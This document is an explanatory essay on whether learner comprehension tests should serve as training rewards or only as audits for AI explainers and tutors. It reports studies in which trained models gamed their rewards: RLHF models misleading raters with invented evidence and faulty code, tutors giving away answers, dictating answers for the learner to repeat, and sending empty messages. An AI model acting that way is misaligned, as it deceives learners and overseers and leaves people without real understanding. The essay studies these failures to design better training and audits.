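# Using tests of learner understanding to audit AI explainers but never to reward them

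## Why a test of understanding might be kept out of the reward

An AI explainer is a system designed to make a person, the learner, understand something, such as how a vaccine works or what a mortgage will cost. Explainers used for teaching are called tutors, and researchers have studied them far more than other explainers. Most new tutors run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the best known, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, reach millions of students. During development, a second language model sometimes stands in for the learner, because simulated learners cost little to run and are always available.

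Developers can check whether an explanation worked by giving learners questions or tasks that test what they understand afterwards. They can then feed the results back into training, which automatically changes the explainer in whatever direction raises the score, or keep the results out of training and use them only to judge the finished system.

### Rewards and Goodhart's law

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which together determine what it writes. In reward training, the model writes several explanations for the same request, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. An algorithm then calculates how to change each weight slightly to make the high-scoring explanations more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The full list of these changes is called the gradient. The algorithm applies them, and the whole process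 repeats, often thousands of times. This strengthens any feature of the text that went along with high scores, whether or not the developers had it in mind.

The reward rarely measures exactly what developers want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three quantities in the common method of training on human ratings: the real aim, such as correct answers; the approval of human raters, who have a few minutes per answer and miss things; and the score from an automatic scorer that imitates the raters. Only the automatic scorer is practical to run at every training step, so its output becomes the reward.

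Approval and the scorer's output are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what one cares about. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Ordinary answers that look right mostly are right, so approval is a decent guide to them. But training goes well beyond ordinary answers and reinforces whatever raises the proxy, including features that do nothing for the real aim. Wen and colleagues measured this effect in models trained to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. After training, human approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the scorer, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the scorers, people went from accepting 41.0% of wrong answers to accepting 65.1%. Although nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, they had learned to cherry-pick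 or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks people tend to run. The models were small by present standards.

### Rewarding what the learner ends up believing

A comprehension test looks like a much better basis for reward than learners' approval. It measures what learners can do, whether or not they enjoyed the lesson, and it has an answer key.

An AI explainer might teach adults how the interest on a loan compounds. The lender adds interest to the debt, and then charges interest on the larger sum. Someone who borrows £1,000 at 20% a year and repays nothing owes £1,728 after three years (1,000 × 1.2³), whereas adding £200 a year would give £1,600. A test might ask for the amount owed after three years, or which of two loans costs more. If the developers made the learners' average score the reward, teaching compounding well would raise it, but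 so would a number of other things.

The explainer could give answers away by working through an example with the same figures as the test. It could also teach learners to exploit the question format. If multiple-choice questions on compound interest usually include the simple-interest figure as a trap, the rule "pick the figure just above the one you first work out" earns marks for people who have no idea why it works. If the explainer has any influence over who stays to the end, it could also end up with learners who are more likely to do well. A dense, discouraging first page drives off people who would have done badly, which raises the average score of those who remain.

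An explainer rewarded for test scores could also instil a confident false belief that happens to match the answer key. A learner who believes that a compounding loan always costs more than a flat-rate one will get full marks on every question that compares two loans at the same rate over several years. But the rule can fail when the rates differ. Over three years without repayments, £1,000 accrues about £158 in interest at 5% compounding and £270 at a flat 9%. A borrower who trusts the rule is arguably worse off than a confused one, because confused people ask questions before they sign.

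The reward is the same number whichever route produced it, and the explainer needs no intention to cheat. Training strengthens what worked.

Scoring a conversation by what the listener believes at the end can reduce accuracy, as a study of political persuasion found. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. In one, chatbots produced at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a separate model picked the reply it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. For the open-source chatbots, this raised the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, although the selection rule did not consider accuracy.

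That is a small effect, and changing someone's opinion is different from teaching them. A comprehension test has an answer key, so an explainer loses marks if it teaches a falsehood about a tested fact. The inaccuracy also does not seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to use fabricated information. The more useful lesson for explainers is that qualities the score leaves out can get worse without anyone benefiting. If a comprehension test is the reward, problems are most likely in the beliefs a learner forms that no question covers.

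### Why the outcome does not separate explaining from manipulating

Rewarding understanding while forbidding manipulation would require telling the two apart, and the essay *how much can value learning be disentangled*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is very hard. Anyone who explains a difficult matter to a less informed person simplifies it, leaves things out and stresses some points over others, and a skilled manipulator does the same. Truthfulness does not distinguish them, because the selection and order of true facts can mislead. The remaining test is whether the person understands the situation better at the end. But the essay concludes that if we reward a system for this, we are "rewarding it for manipulating us", because the reward gives it a motive to aim for a particular set of mental states.

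One reader objected in the comments that, on this definition, every teacher manipulates their students, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. The objection seems right about the word "manipulation", since most people use it to describe someone's methods, and a good teacher's methods are fine.

 

The objection does not resolve a harder problem, which another comment illustrates with a small calculation. Someone choosing between two gambles expects them to pay 1 and 2 on average, when the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. Both estimates are too high but in the right order, so the person picks the better gamble. If they then see a long run of accurate results from the better gamble only, they correct that estimate to 2/3, leave the other at 1, and switch to the worse gamble. A test on the facts they saw would count this as a success, even though learning those facts improved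 their picture of the world and still led them to a worse choice.

Defining manipulation by its means avoids some of this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, whatever the outcome. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, a model instructed to manipulate used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a position to argue for. Yet people's beliefs and actions afterwards did not differ significantly between the two, so someone looking only at outcomes would have been unlikely to identify the manipulative model.

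Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and whose owners judge its plans by what a camera will show. A plan that tampers with the camera scores as well as one that stops a thief. When a comprehension score is the reward, the learner's mind is like the camera, because the explainer acts directly on what measures its success. To address the related worry that an AI might find it easier to make people satisfied than to serve them, Christiano and colleagues suggest separating the people who judge an outcome from the people who live in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making someone easy to please.

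### Rewarding the explaining instead

A process reward applies a similar idea to explainers. It scores how the system explains, for instance how accurate and complete it is, regardless of what the learner ends up believing. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training tutors that teach by asking questions, has a judge model read the whole dialogue and score its correctness, teaching and emotional support. For the loan explainer, a judge could check that the explanation gets every figure right, covers the rate and length of the loan, and warns what a missed payment does to the debt. Misleading the learner would not raise this score, and a false rule about flat-rate loans would lower it even if no test question would have exposed the error.

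Some developers mix the two approaches. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) describes a reward that first penalises direct answers, invented facts and rule violations, then adds a score for the teaching to a score for the student's progress. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports on tutors trained for learning gains and argues that these gains are the right objective but not sufficient on their own.

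A process reward also relies on a proxy, the judge's score. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a small model trained on a reward for length, formatting and following instructions, with nothing about content, beat its untrained version in 68% of comparisons on teaching quality. Tidy layout may help readers a little, but probably not that much, and because a judge made the comparisons, they cannot show whether anyone learned more. A reward based on ratings of educational quality raised the figure to 78%, but the model trained on it lost most comparisons on following instructions.

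Research on tutors has mostly stopped at this kind of evidence. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that 76 had at least assessed the quality of the teaching. Ten had measured learning in people, and one had tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies did not set out to show learning, so they did not fail by leaving it unmeasured. But the gap matters because teaching that looks good when assessed can leave learners no better off. One tutor in the survey, Ruffle&Riley, kept students more engaged than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning.

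A pure process reward may also produce bad explainers by design. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* rejects the idea of an AI that supplies information but has no stake in what people conclude from it. It argues that to get something new and unintuitive across, an explainer has to care whether the other person understands, notice where they are confused and try another explanation. This is persuasive for new discoveries, where nobody yet knows what a good explanation looks like, but less so for compound interest, which teachers have been explaining for centuries and for which a decent checklist is easy to write. A process reward can also give marks for responding to confusion, and the judge in *PEARL* does take the student's state into account. But this makes the reward depend partly on a guess about the learner's understanding,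 and the guess may be wrong.

### The audit-only proposal

Someone therefore still has to find out whether learners understand. Under the audit-only proposal, developers do this with a comprehension test that they use only to judge a finished explainer, never to reward it. Let R be the process reward and A the learners' average test score, or audit score. Training changes the explainer's weights to raise R. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights, try the explainer on learners and compute A. They never use A to compute a gradient or to train an automatic scorer.

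Developers do see the audit score, however, and may respond by releasing the explainer, dropping it, or changing something and training another. Each trained candidate, with its data, prompt and settings, is called a version, and each occasion when the developers learn an audit result and can act on it is called a look. Rejecting a version because of its score still favors explainers that score well on the audit, though less strongly than training on the score does.

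The loan explainer illustrates this. Its developers train it on the process reward and audit each version on 400 adults, who work through the topic with the explainer and then take the test. Suppose the first version averages 61%. The developers guess that the part about missed payments is weak and add training examples on it, and the next version averages 64%. They then try a version with a shorter prompt, which averages 62%, and drop it. After a year and a dozen versions, the average is 75%.

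The test was never part of the reward, but people who wanted a higher audit score decided what to keep, drop and revise on the way to the final version. Those decisions put selection pressure on the explainer, and any rise in the audit score that comes about by a route other than the reward is indirect optimisation. Some of those 14 points may reflect borrowers understanding their debts better, and some may come from the giveaways and false rules that the developers kept the test out of the reward to avoid. How many times can the team check the score before a high one stops being good evidence of understanding? If the score does stop reflecting understanding, what will have changed in the explainer, and who or what will have changed it?

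## How an audit measures what learners understood

An audit score is an average, and the choice of questions, learners and timing determines which of an explainer's faults can show up in it. For example, if learners take the test with the chatbot still open, an explainer that simply hands out answers will get an excellent score.

### From pre-test to comparison group

A full audit starts with a pre-test of what learners already know. They then work with the explainer and take a post-test with problems that neither they nor the explainer has seen. A delayed test, a week or more later, measures how much they have retained. A comparison group takes the same tests but learns some other way, such as from a leaflet or a human teacher. The auditors assign people to groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in how they are taught.

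*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) followed most of these steps with 2,383 students and questions modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Between the pre-test and the post-test, each student spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Former GRE question writers wrote new problems, because old ones might have been in the models' training data. The researchers also randomly swapped which test came first, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning. Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the video group, and by about as much as students with human tutors.

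The comparison group limits what we can conclude from such a result. No group in this study practised alone, so some of the 6 points may come from spending an hour on problems, whoever set them. Some models that scored poorly on teaching still matched the human tutors on learning gains.

Learners who start at different levels have different amounts of room to improve. The normalised gain allows for this by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible, with both scores written as fractions:

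normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

A group that goes from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a normalised gain of 0.5. A group that goes from 80% to 90% also gets 0.5, although it improved by only 10 points. The formula is safer to use on group averages than on individuals, because someone who slips from 90% to 80% gets −1 and someone who starts on full marks gets no score at all. Whatever the measure, an audit should credit the explainer only with what it adds beyond the alternative. If a leaflet takes similar readers from 40% to 60%, a normalised gain of 0.33, then an explainer that takes its readers from 40% to 70% has added 10 points, not 30.

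Random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison once people leave. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, a 2026 trial of an AI tutor in GCSE science, lost 285 of its 929 pupils between the tests. The comparison group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the tutored group lost 27.7%. Among those who stayed, the tutored pupils did better by 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how far scores spread around their average). The true benefit was larger than that if the extra leavers in the comparison group were mostly weak pupils, and smaller if they were mostly strong ones.

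### What different questions pick up

Near transfer means solving a problem much like the ones in the lesson, such as a loan with new figures. Far transfer means applying the same idea to a problem that looks different, such as working out how savings grow. If an explainer has taught only a procedure, its learners may do well on near transfer but fail on far transfer.

Test results can change a good deal when the questions move even modestly beyond the lesson. In a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) compared three kinds of help after a wrong answer in maths: a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. When pupils retried the same question, 93.0% succeeded after LearnLM's help, 91.2%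 after a human tutor's and 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%. LearnLM's lead over the hints fell from almost 28 points to 10. Its lead over the human tutors on the new topic was uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

A delayed test can identify explanations that people follow at the time and then forget. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI for this work scored 7.2 points higher than the others on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher on a test a week later. No one could use AI during either test. In a sample of this size, the apparent drop in the advantage could be due to chance.

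To catch planted false beliefs, auditors need questions that people who hold those beliefs would get wrong. For the false rule about flat-rate loans, they could ask which costs more over three years without repayments, 5% compounding or a flat 9%. People who guess will get this right about half the time. If only 20% of the explainer's learners get it right, they have probably picked up something false. Multiple-choice questions with more options can also detect false beliefs if each wrong option matches a known misconception, as in Eedi's questions. Auditors can only write such questions for errors they have thought of, so it also helps to ask some learners to explain their answers in their own words.

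Auditors can also ask how sure learners are of each answer, which separates confident mistakes from guesses. If learners are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they feel 80% sure of will be right. But confidence ratings can't replace the test. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students rated their own knowledge about the same with or without AI, even though the AI group knew more. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in another trial, of AI help in high-school maths, students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

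### Performance with help and without it

That trial is the best-known case of pupils doing better in practice without learning more. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, and gave others a version with teacher-designed hints. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints version than with no AI. When pupils then worked alone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The hints removed most of this harm but did not produce a clear gain. Anyone who judged the tools by practice grades would have ranked the ordinary chatbot above no chatbot.

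Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar reversal within 15 minutes. Adults worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults could use a chatbot that had the solutions. Everyone then did three more problems without help. The AI group solved 57% of these and the comparison group 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and the chatbot helped weak participants reach three, so the AI group may have kept more of them. A second experiment screened people with a pre-test instead, and the gap narrowed, with the AI group solving 71% and the comparison group 77%. Auditors should therefore base exclusions on information from before the lesson.

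How people used the help seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Similarly, Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them lost their advantage within a week, while students who used it to explain things kept most of theirs. People in both studies chose how to use AI, so the differences may partly reflect what kind of student asks for answers.

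Pupils can also do well in practice without lasting learning when nobody gives them the answers. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a rule with more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee that required them to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The rule raised the share who did so by 28.7 percentage points, but on its own it brought no clear improvement on a test a week later. Among pupils under the rule, those who also had an AI tutor scored about three points higher on material they had practised, a result on the edge of statistical significance. They scored no higher on material they had not practised.

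In other trials, students who did well with help also did well later without it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results in supervised, in-person exams among 7,200 students whose own teachers had designed the AI tools. The LearnLM pupils did well both on the retry and on the next topic. Since performance with help is such an unreliable guide to what learners understood, an audit has to test them without the explainer, and someone has to check that they aren't using it. Contractor and Reyes found more rule-breaking on the first test among students who had just had access to AI, and estimated that this rule-breaking accounted for around a fifth of the immediate gain.

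### What a short test misses

Dependence on an explainer builds up over months. Liu and colleagues saw an early sign of this in their first experiment, where people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. But a single session cannot show whether someone who has had an explainer for a year still tries to work things out. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for such effects in eleven quarters of data from a commercial maths platform, and reports that generative AI reduced both study time and the knowledge students gained from studying. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the conclusion rests on comparing problems and settings where AI was more likely to do the work with those where it was less likely.

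A supervised hour also doesn't show whether people would choose to use the explainer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils with access to Khanmigo over two years. Almost all tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The gain in maths was about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI.

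Longer trials can detect some of this. In their first trial, the LearnLM team and Eedi switched pupils between human and AI tutors from session to session, so they could not measure the cumulative effect of either. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a follow-up trial in which each pupil keeps one kind of help for a whole term and takes an independent standardised test before and after. The trial launched with 1,525 pupils in ten schools.

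A slanted choice of topics is harder to catch, even in a long trial. Suppose a lender's explainer teaches compounding perfectly but never mentions that borrowers can save money by repaying early. If the auditors write their questions from the explainer's own list of topics, the omission won't lower its score. Questions from an independent list would help, but no test of reasonable length covers everything a borrower might have wanted to know.

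### Simulated learners

Human learners are slow to recruit and have to be paid. Liu and colleagues paid $2.60 for a session of about 13 minutes, or $1,040 for 400 people. Contractor and Reyes paid $50 to each student who came to both of their sessions, which would be $20,000 for 400. Northcutt and colleagues invited some 70,000 students over two months to get their sample, and a delayed test adds at least another week to any audit. Northcutt and colleagues' cheapest AI tutor cost under seven cents for a whole session. If a model playing the learner costs about the same as the tutor, 400 simulated sessions would cost around $50 in total and could all run in one afternoon.

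Simulated learners rarely make the same mistakes as real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write the pupil's next message in real maths chats between pupils and tutors. Where the real pupil had made an error, models that were only instructed to act like a student made the same error 1% to 3% of the time. Models trained further on real chats did so 5% to 8% of the time. This is a strict standard, because the same pupil might make a different error on another day. Still, an audit of the loan explainer depends on learners bringing real misconceptions about interest to the lesson.

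*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) cites evidence that telling a model to act like a weaker student can lower its scores without reliably reproducing learners' patterns of error. The model may also appear to learn compound interest from a terrible explanation because it already understands the concept. Adak and colleagues list several such hazards, including fake confusion and knowledge that leaks into the simulated student's answers, and note that all of them make the tutor look better than it is.

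The most important requirement for a simulated learner in an audit is that it gains more from a good explanation than from a bad one, as a person would. A simulator can sound just like a teenager and still fail this requirement. *StudentSim* (2026) suggests that controlled studies giving real students the same guidance could check how closely a simulator follows them. Until a simulator has passed such a check for the kind of lesson being audited, its scores are weak evidence about people.

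Simulated learners seem more useful for deciding what to test on people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Kim (2023), one of the researchers, explains in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that they first tried to teach each concept to another AI, and that this step eliminated 96% of the concepts. The grandmasters then chose moves in a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and chose moves in new positions. All four improved, but with so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task.

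### The noise in a single audit

Even a well-designed audit gives a slightly different answer each time, because it samples different people. Suppose that scores on the loan test have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the developers split their 400 adults evenly between the explainer and a leaflet. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance error in it, is then

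√(20²/200 + 20²/200) = 2 points.

About 95% of such audits would give an estimate within 4 points of the true difference. If the explainer really beats the leaflet by 4 points, the audit has about an even chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. Halving the standard error to 1 point would take four times as many people, or 1,600.

A pre-test reduces the noise more cheaply than recruiting more people, because it accounts for much of the variation between learners. Eedi Labs assume in their plan that pupils' starting scores and other background facts explain half the variance in final scores. In the loan audit, that would cut the standard error from 2 points to 1.4, as much as doubling the number of people would.

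Scores usually differ less between two versions of an explainer than between an explainer and a leaflet. The loan explainer's second version scored 3 points higher than its first. With 200 people on each version and no pre-test, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time by chance, and the risk of mistaking chance for improvement grows when developers pick the best of several versions.

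## What happens when a tutor is trained on a teaching metric

Training a tutor on test scores takes far more lessons than auditing one. A typical run for one recent maths tutor involved about 25,600 complete lessons, each followed by a test, in 10 to 12 hours. Only simulated learners can take lessons at that rate, so researchers who reward tutors for how much their learners learn have mostly used them. These experiments are good evidence of how training changes a tutor but much weaker evidence of what people would learn from that tutor.

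### Rewarding success on the tutored problem

The simplest approach is to test the learner on the problem it has just discussed with the tutor. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor this way, with a method now known as TutorRL. The simulated learner was a language model that solved each maths problem between 1% and 60% of the time unaided. After a conversation of up to 16 messages, it attempted the same problem several more times with the whole conversation still in front of it. A judge model also checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether its help was constructive. The reward was

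reward = s − λ(1 − p)

where s is the share of correct attempts, p is 1 if the conversation passed every check and 0 if it failed any, and λ is a penalty that the developers choose.

With λ at 0, only the learner's success counts, and the surest way to raise it is to state the answer for the learner to copy. After training, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%, and the learner's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points over a conversation, compared with 11.3 points before training. With λ at 0.75, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 10.6% of conversations, and the learner's success rate rose by 25.3 points.

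With a penalty λ of 0.75, telling the answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if the learner then succeeds every time. Patient guidance gets a higher reward only if the learner succeeds more than 25% of the time, which may not happen on the hardest problems. At a λ of 1 or above, telling should never get a higher reward than guidance that passes the checks, yet the tutors trained with λ at 1 and 1.25 still gave away 18.4% and 15.1% of solutions. A different judge model counted these leaks, so the training judge may have missed some of them. Tutors trained with a low penalty also gave answers away in fragments, with questions such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to.

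The same shortcut appeared in medical teaching. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of medical students through a patient's case. When an early reward depended on whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too soon. The researchers do not report how often this happened. Their final reward scores the teaching instead, including whether the tutor asks open questions and analyses each student's reasoning.

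Rewarding the tutor's manner of teaching also caused problems. When the researchers rewarded friendliness, the tutor became so agreeable that it sometimes left a dangerous medical inference uncorrected. They therefore added a veto that replaces the whole reward with −15 if the tutor says something unsafe or medically wrong, or breaks the required format. Between 8% and 12% of early training conversations triggered the veto, but fewer than 2% of later ones did. In a trial with 200 medical students, the finished tutor received an average rating of 8.61 out of 10, slightly above the 8.42 for OpenAI's o3. The trial did not measure what the students learned.

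### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

TutorRL's test reused the practice question and let the learner use the tutor's notes. *The Assistance Dilemma*, by some of the same researchers, describes a reward that corrects both faults.

The test problem is now a variant of the tutored one, with new numbers or a new story. In one lesson, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the learner has to find m² − 2m + 1, which is 8. In the test, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the learner has to find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Remembering "8" doesn't help, but a learner who noticed that the first equation makes m² − 2m equal to 7 can use the same idea again. A language model wrote the variants, and the researchers kept only those for which the model got the expected answer again when it solved them afresh.

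Before the test, the researchers also replace each of the tutor's messages with the placeholder "(hidden)". The simulated learner's weights never change, so its only record of the lesson is the text in its context. With the tutor's messages hidden, it can use only what it wrote itself.

The learner attempts the variant 16 times in this state, and the researchers compare its success rate with its rate on the same variant without a lesson. The score, g, is the normalised gain if the learner improved and the plain difference if it got worse.

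Two checks, which the researchers call gates, determine whether g counts. A judge model reads the conversation and votes three times on each gate. Everything the tutor said must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution, which includes leaving the learner only trivial steps. The reward is then

- g × e, if the conversation passes both gates and g is positive
- g, if it passes both gates and g is zero or negative
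- −0.2, if it fails either gate

where e is a number between 0 and 1 that falls if the tutor writes or reasons at too great a length. Suppose the learner solves the variant 25% of the time before the lesson and 55% after it. Then g is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, and a concise tutor that passes both gates earns 0.4. A tutor that gave the answer away earns −0.2, however well the learner does.

To see what each part of the reward contributed, the researchers trained a small version of the tutor with the full reward and then three more times, leaving out a different part each time. They tested all four versions on 494 new problems. They also had a separate scoring model compare the tutor's next message with the one a human teacher had written at the same point in conversations from two tutoring collections, MathDial and Eedi.

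| Reward used in training | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the teacher's message, MathDial | Preferred to the teacher's message, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Without the new problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | +0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |

The four tutors are equally good by the measure used in the reward. But without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often (95% intervals of 57% to 65% without the gates and 27% to 35% with them). Once the tutor's words were hidden, giving away the solution no longer raised the reward. It didn't lower the reward either, because this learner improved by about the same amount whether it worked the answer out or copied it, so training didn't discourage the habit.

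The MathDial comparison shows differences between the tutors that don't appear in the simulated gain. On Eedi, the tutor trained without the gates did about as well as the one trained with them, so the results from the two collections don't fully agree. The 13% in the last row is unreliable because that tutor often hit its length limit while reasoning, and over a quarter of its messages to the learner were blank as a result.

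The simulated gain was also poor at ranking tutors that had never trained on it. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still achieved gains of +0.13 and +0.14, while every competent tutor fell between +0.19 and +0.29. The researchers call the gain a weak instrument for this purpose and base their claims about quality on the separate benchmarks. An auditor using this score with this learner would have had trouble distinguishing a tutor that teaches from one that mostly gives away answers.

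### What the tutor stopped doing

The researchers also compared how their largest tutor taught before and after training. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Neither behavior was part of the reward, so this is good evidence that rewarding learning can lead to sound teaching habits that nobody specified.

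The tutor stopped setting independent work entirely. Teachers set such work to withdraw their support gradually, and it helps students on later problems, which they have to solve alone. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor was not rewarded for time spent on independent work. This could matter a great deal for human students, since a tutor that never withdraws its support is likely to encourage dependence. Encouragement stayed at about 2% of the tutor's moves because the tutor was not rewarded for it.

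During development, the tutors also exploited the reward. Some told the learner the answer and asked it to repeat it, so the answer remained in the learner's messages even when the tutor's were hidden. Others sent empty messages and got credit for progress the learner made unaided. The researchers watched for such behaviour by reading conversations and having an independent judge score how much of the work the learner did. The correctness gate now also fails a tutor that dictates lines for the learner to repeat.

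### A process metric that made teaching worse

Rewarding the teaching itself avoids the answer-telling problem, at least in its simplest form. But a process reward can fail in a different way, as Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) found in *The learner who does not learn* when they built a metric of how well a tutor adapts to its learner.

The tutor received a short description of an invented learner and had to plan five activities. For each activity it made five choices, such as how much guidance to give, each from a menu of four options. Each choice received a score from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner, based on tables drawn from theories of learning. The plan's score was the average over all 25 choices and did not depend on what anyone learned.

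Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged +0.29 over 2,000 such cases. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried to correct the 30 lowest-scoring cases. Gemini's weights are not public, so they used Qwen3-32B, an open model that had scored almost the same on those cases. They trained it to imitate the highest-scoring plans for 589 cases, including the 30. The average score on the 30 rose from +0.05 to +0.42. Thirty-one people with education degrees then rated the plans without knowing which had changed. The average rating fell from 4.46 out of 5 for the original plans to 3.03 for the corrected ones. Ratings of eight plans that had stayed the same barely changed.

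Much of what went wrong follows from how the metric is calculated. It scores each activity separately, against a description of the learner that never changes, and then averages the scores. Suppose repeated practice scores 0.8 for a certain learner and every other type of task scores less. A plan that uses repeated practice in all five activities averages 0.8 for task type, and swapping in anything else lowers the average. The highest-scoring plan therefore makes the same choices in all five activities. The trained model produced such plans in every case, including 200 it had never seen.

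The model stopped adapting one of the five kinds of choice, the type of mental task, and gave the same option to all 200 of these unseen learners. Its score for that choice dropped from 0.24 to 0.04. The overall average, which was supposed to measure adaptation, still rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because the other four scores improved.

The metric was difficult to fix. When the researchers trained models on plans that kept some variety, the score rose from 0.185 to 0.25 at best, compared with 0.40 for the repetitive plans. They also rescored the plans assuming that the learner progresses from one activity to the next, so that the best choice changes along the way. This cut the corrected plans' lead from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse it.

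Generic descriptions also caused some of the fall in ratings. The plans used for training came with short stock descriptions, and the trained model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions word for word from that stock, so the educators were also comparing generic text with text written for the learner. Still, the repetition bothered them. When asked for a plan's weakest aspect, they complained of monotony in 19% to 25% of comments on the corrected plans and in at most 3% of comments on the originals. Those who complained of it gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from the others.

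Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure can still be unsafe to optimise. The arithmetic supports this, but it is less clear that their own measure was valid. Before any training, educators rated the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring plans almost equally, at 4.46 and 4.39. However, almost every plan got a 4 or a 5, which would have hidden all but large differences. The researchers also trained directly on the plans that scored highest on the metric. Training with a reward would push towards the same plans but might not go as far.

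Even so, a process reward is not safe by default. Developers still have to work out what kind of explanation would score highest, preferably before training. For the loan explainer, a checklist that gives a mark for every worked example would favour an explanation with forty examples.

### The case for rewarding learning anyway

*The Assistance Dilemma* argues that learning gain is the right objective if developers measure it well and add constraints, which conflicts with the audit-only proposal. The results give this view some support. The scoring model rated the largest tutor's messages above the human teachers' 89% of the time on MathDial, up from 82% before training, although on Eedi the figure fell from 84% to 82%. In separate lessons with a different simulated learner and judge, the tutor's score for giving well-judged support rose from 0.60 to 0.96. It probably would not have improved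 there if it had only learned to exploit one learner or one judge.

Dropping the outcome from the reward also has a drawback. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one tutor on the judges' approval alone. It gave away only 3.4% of solutions, but its learner's success rose by 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. The comparison favors the untrained tutor, which gave away far more answers, but a tutor that avoids every fault on the judges' list may still not help much.

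One trial with real students also supports training on how learners respond. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high-school trial in which a system used reward training to adjust the difficulty of each student's practice. Its students did better in an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. The training controlled which exercises came next, so the system had less opportunity to learn to give away answers than if its explanations had been trained.

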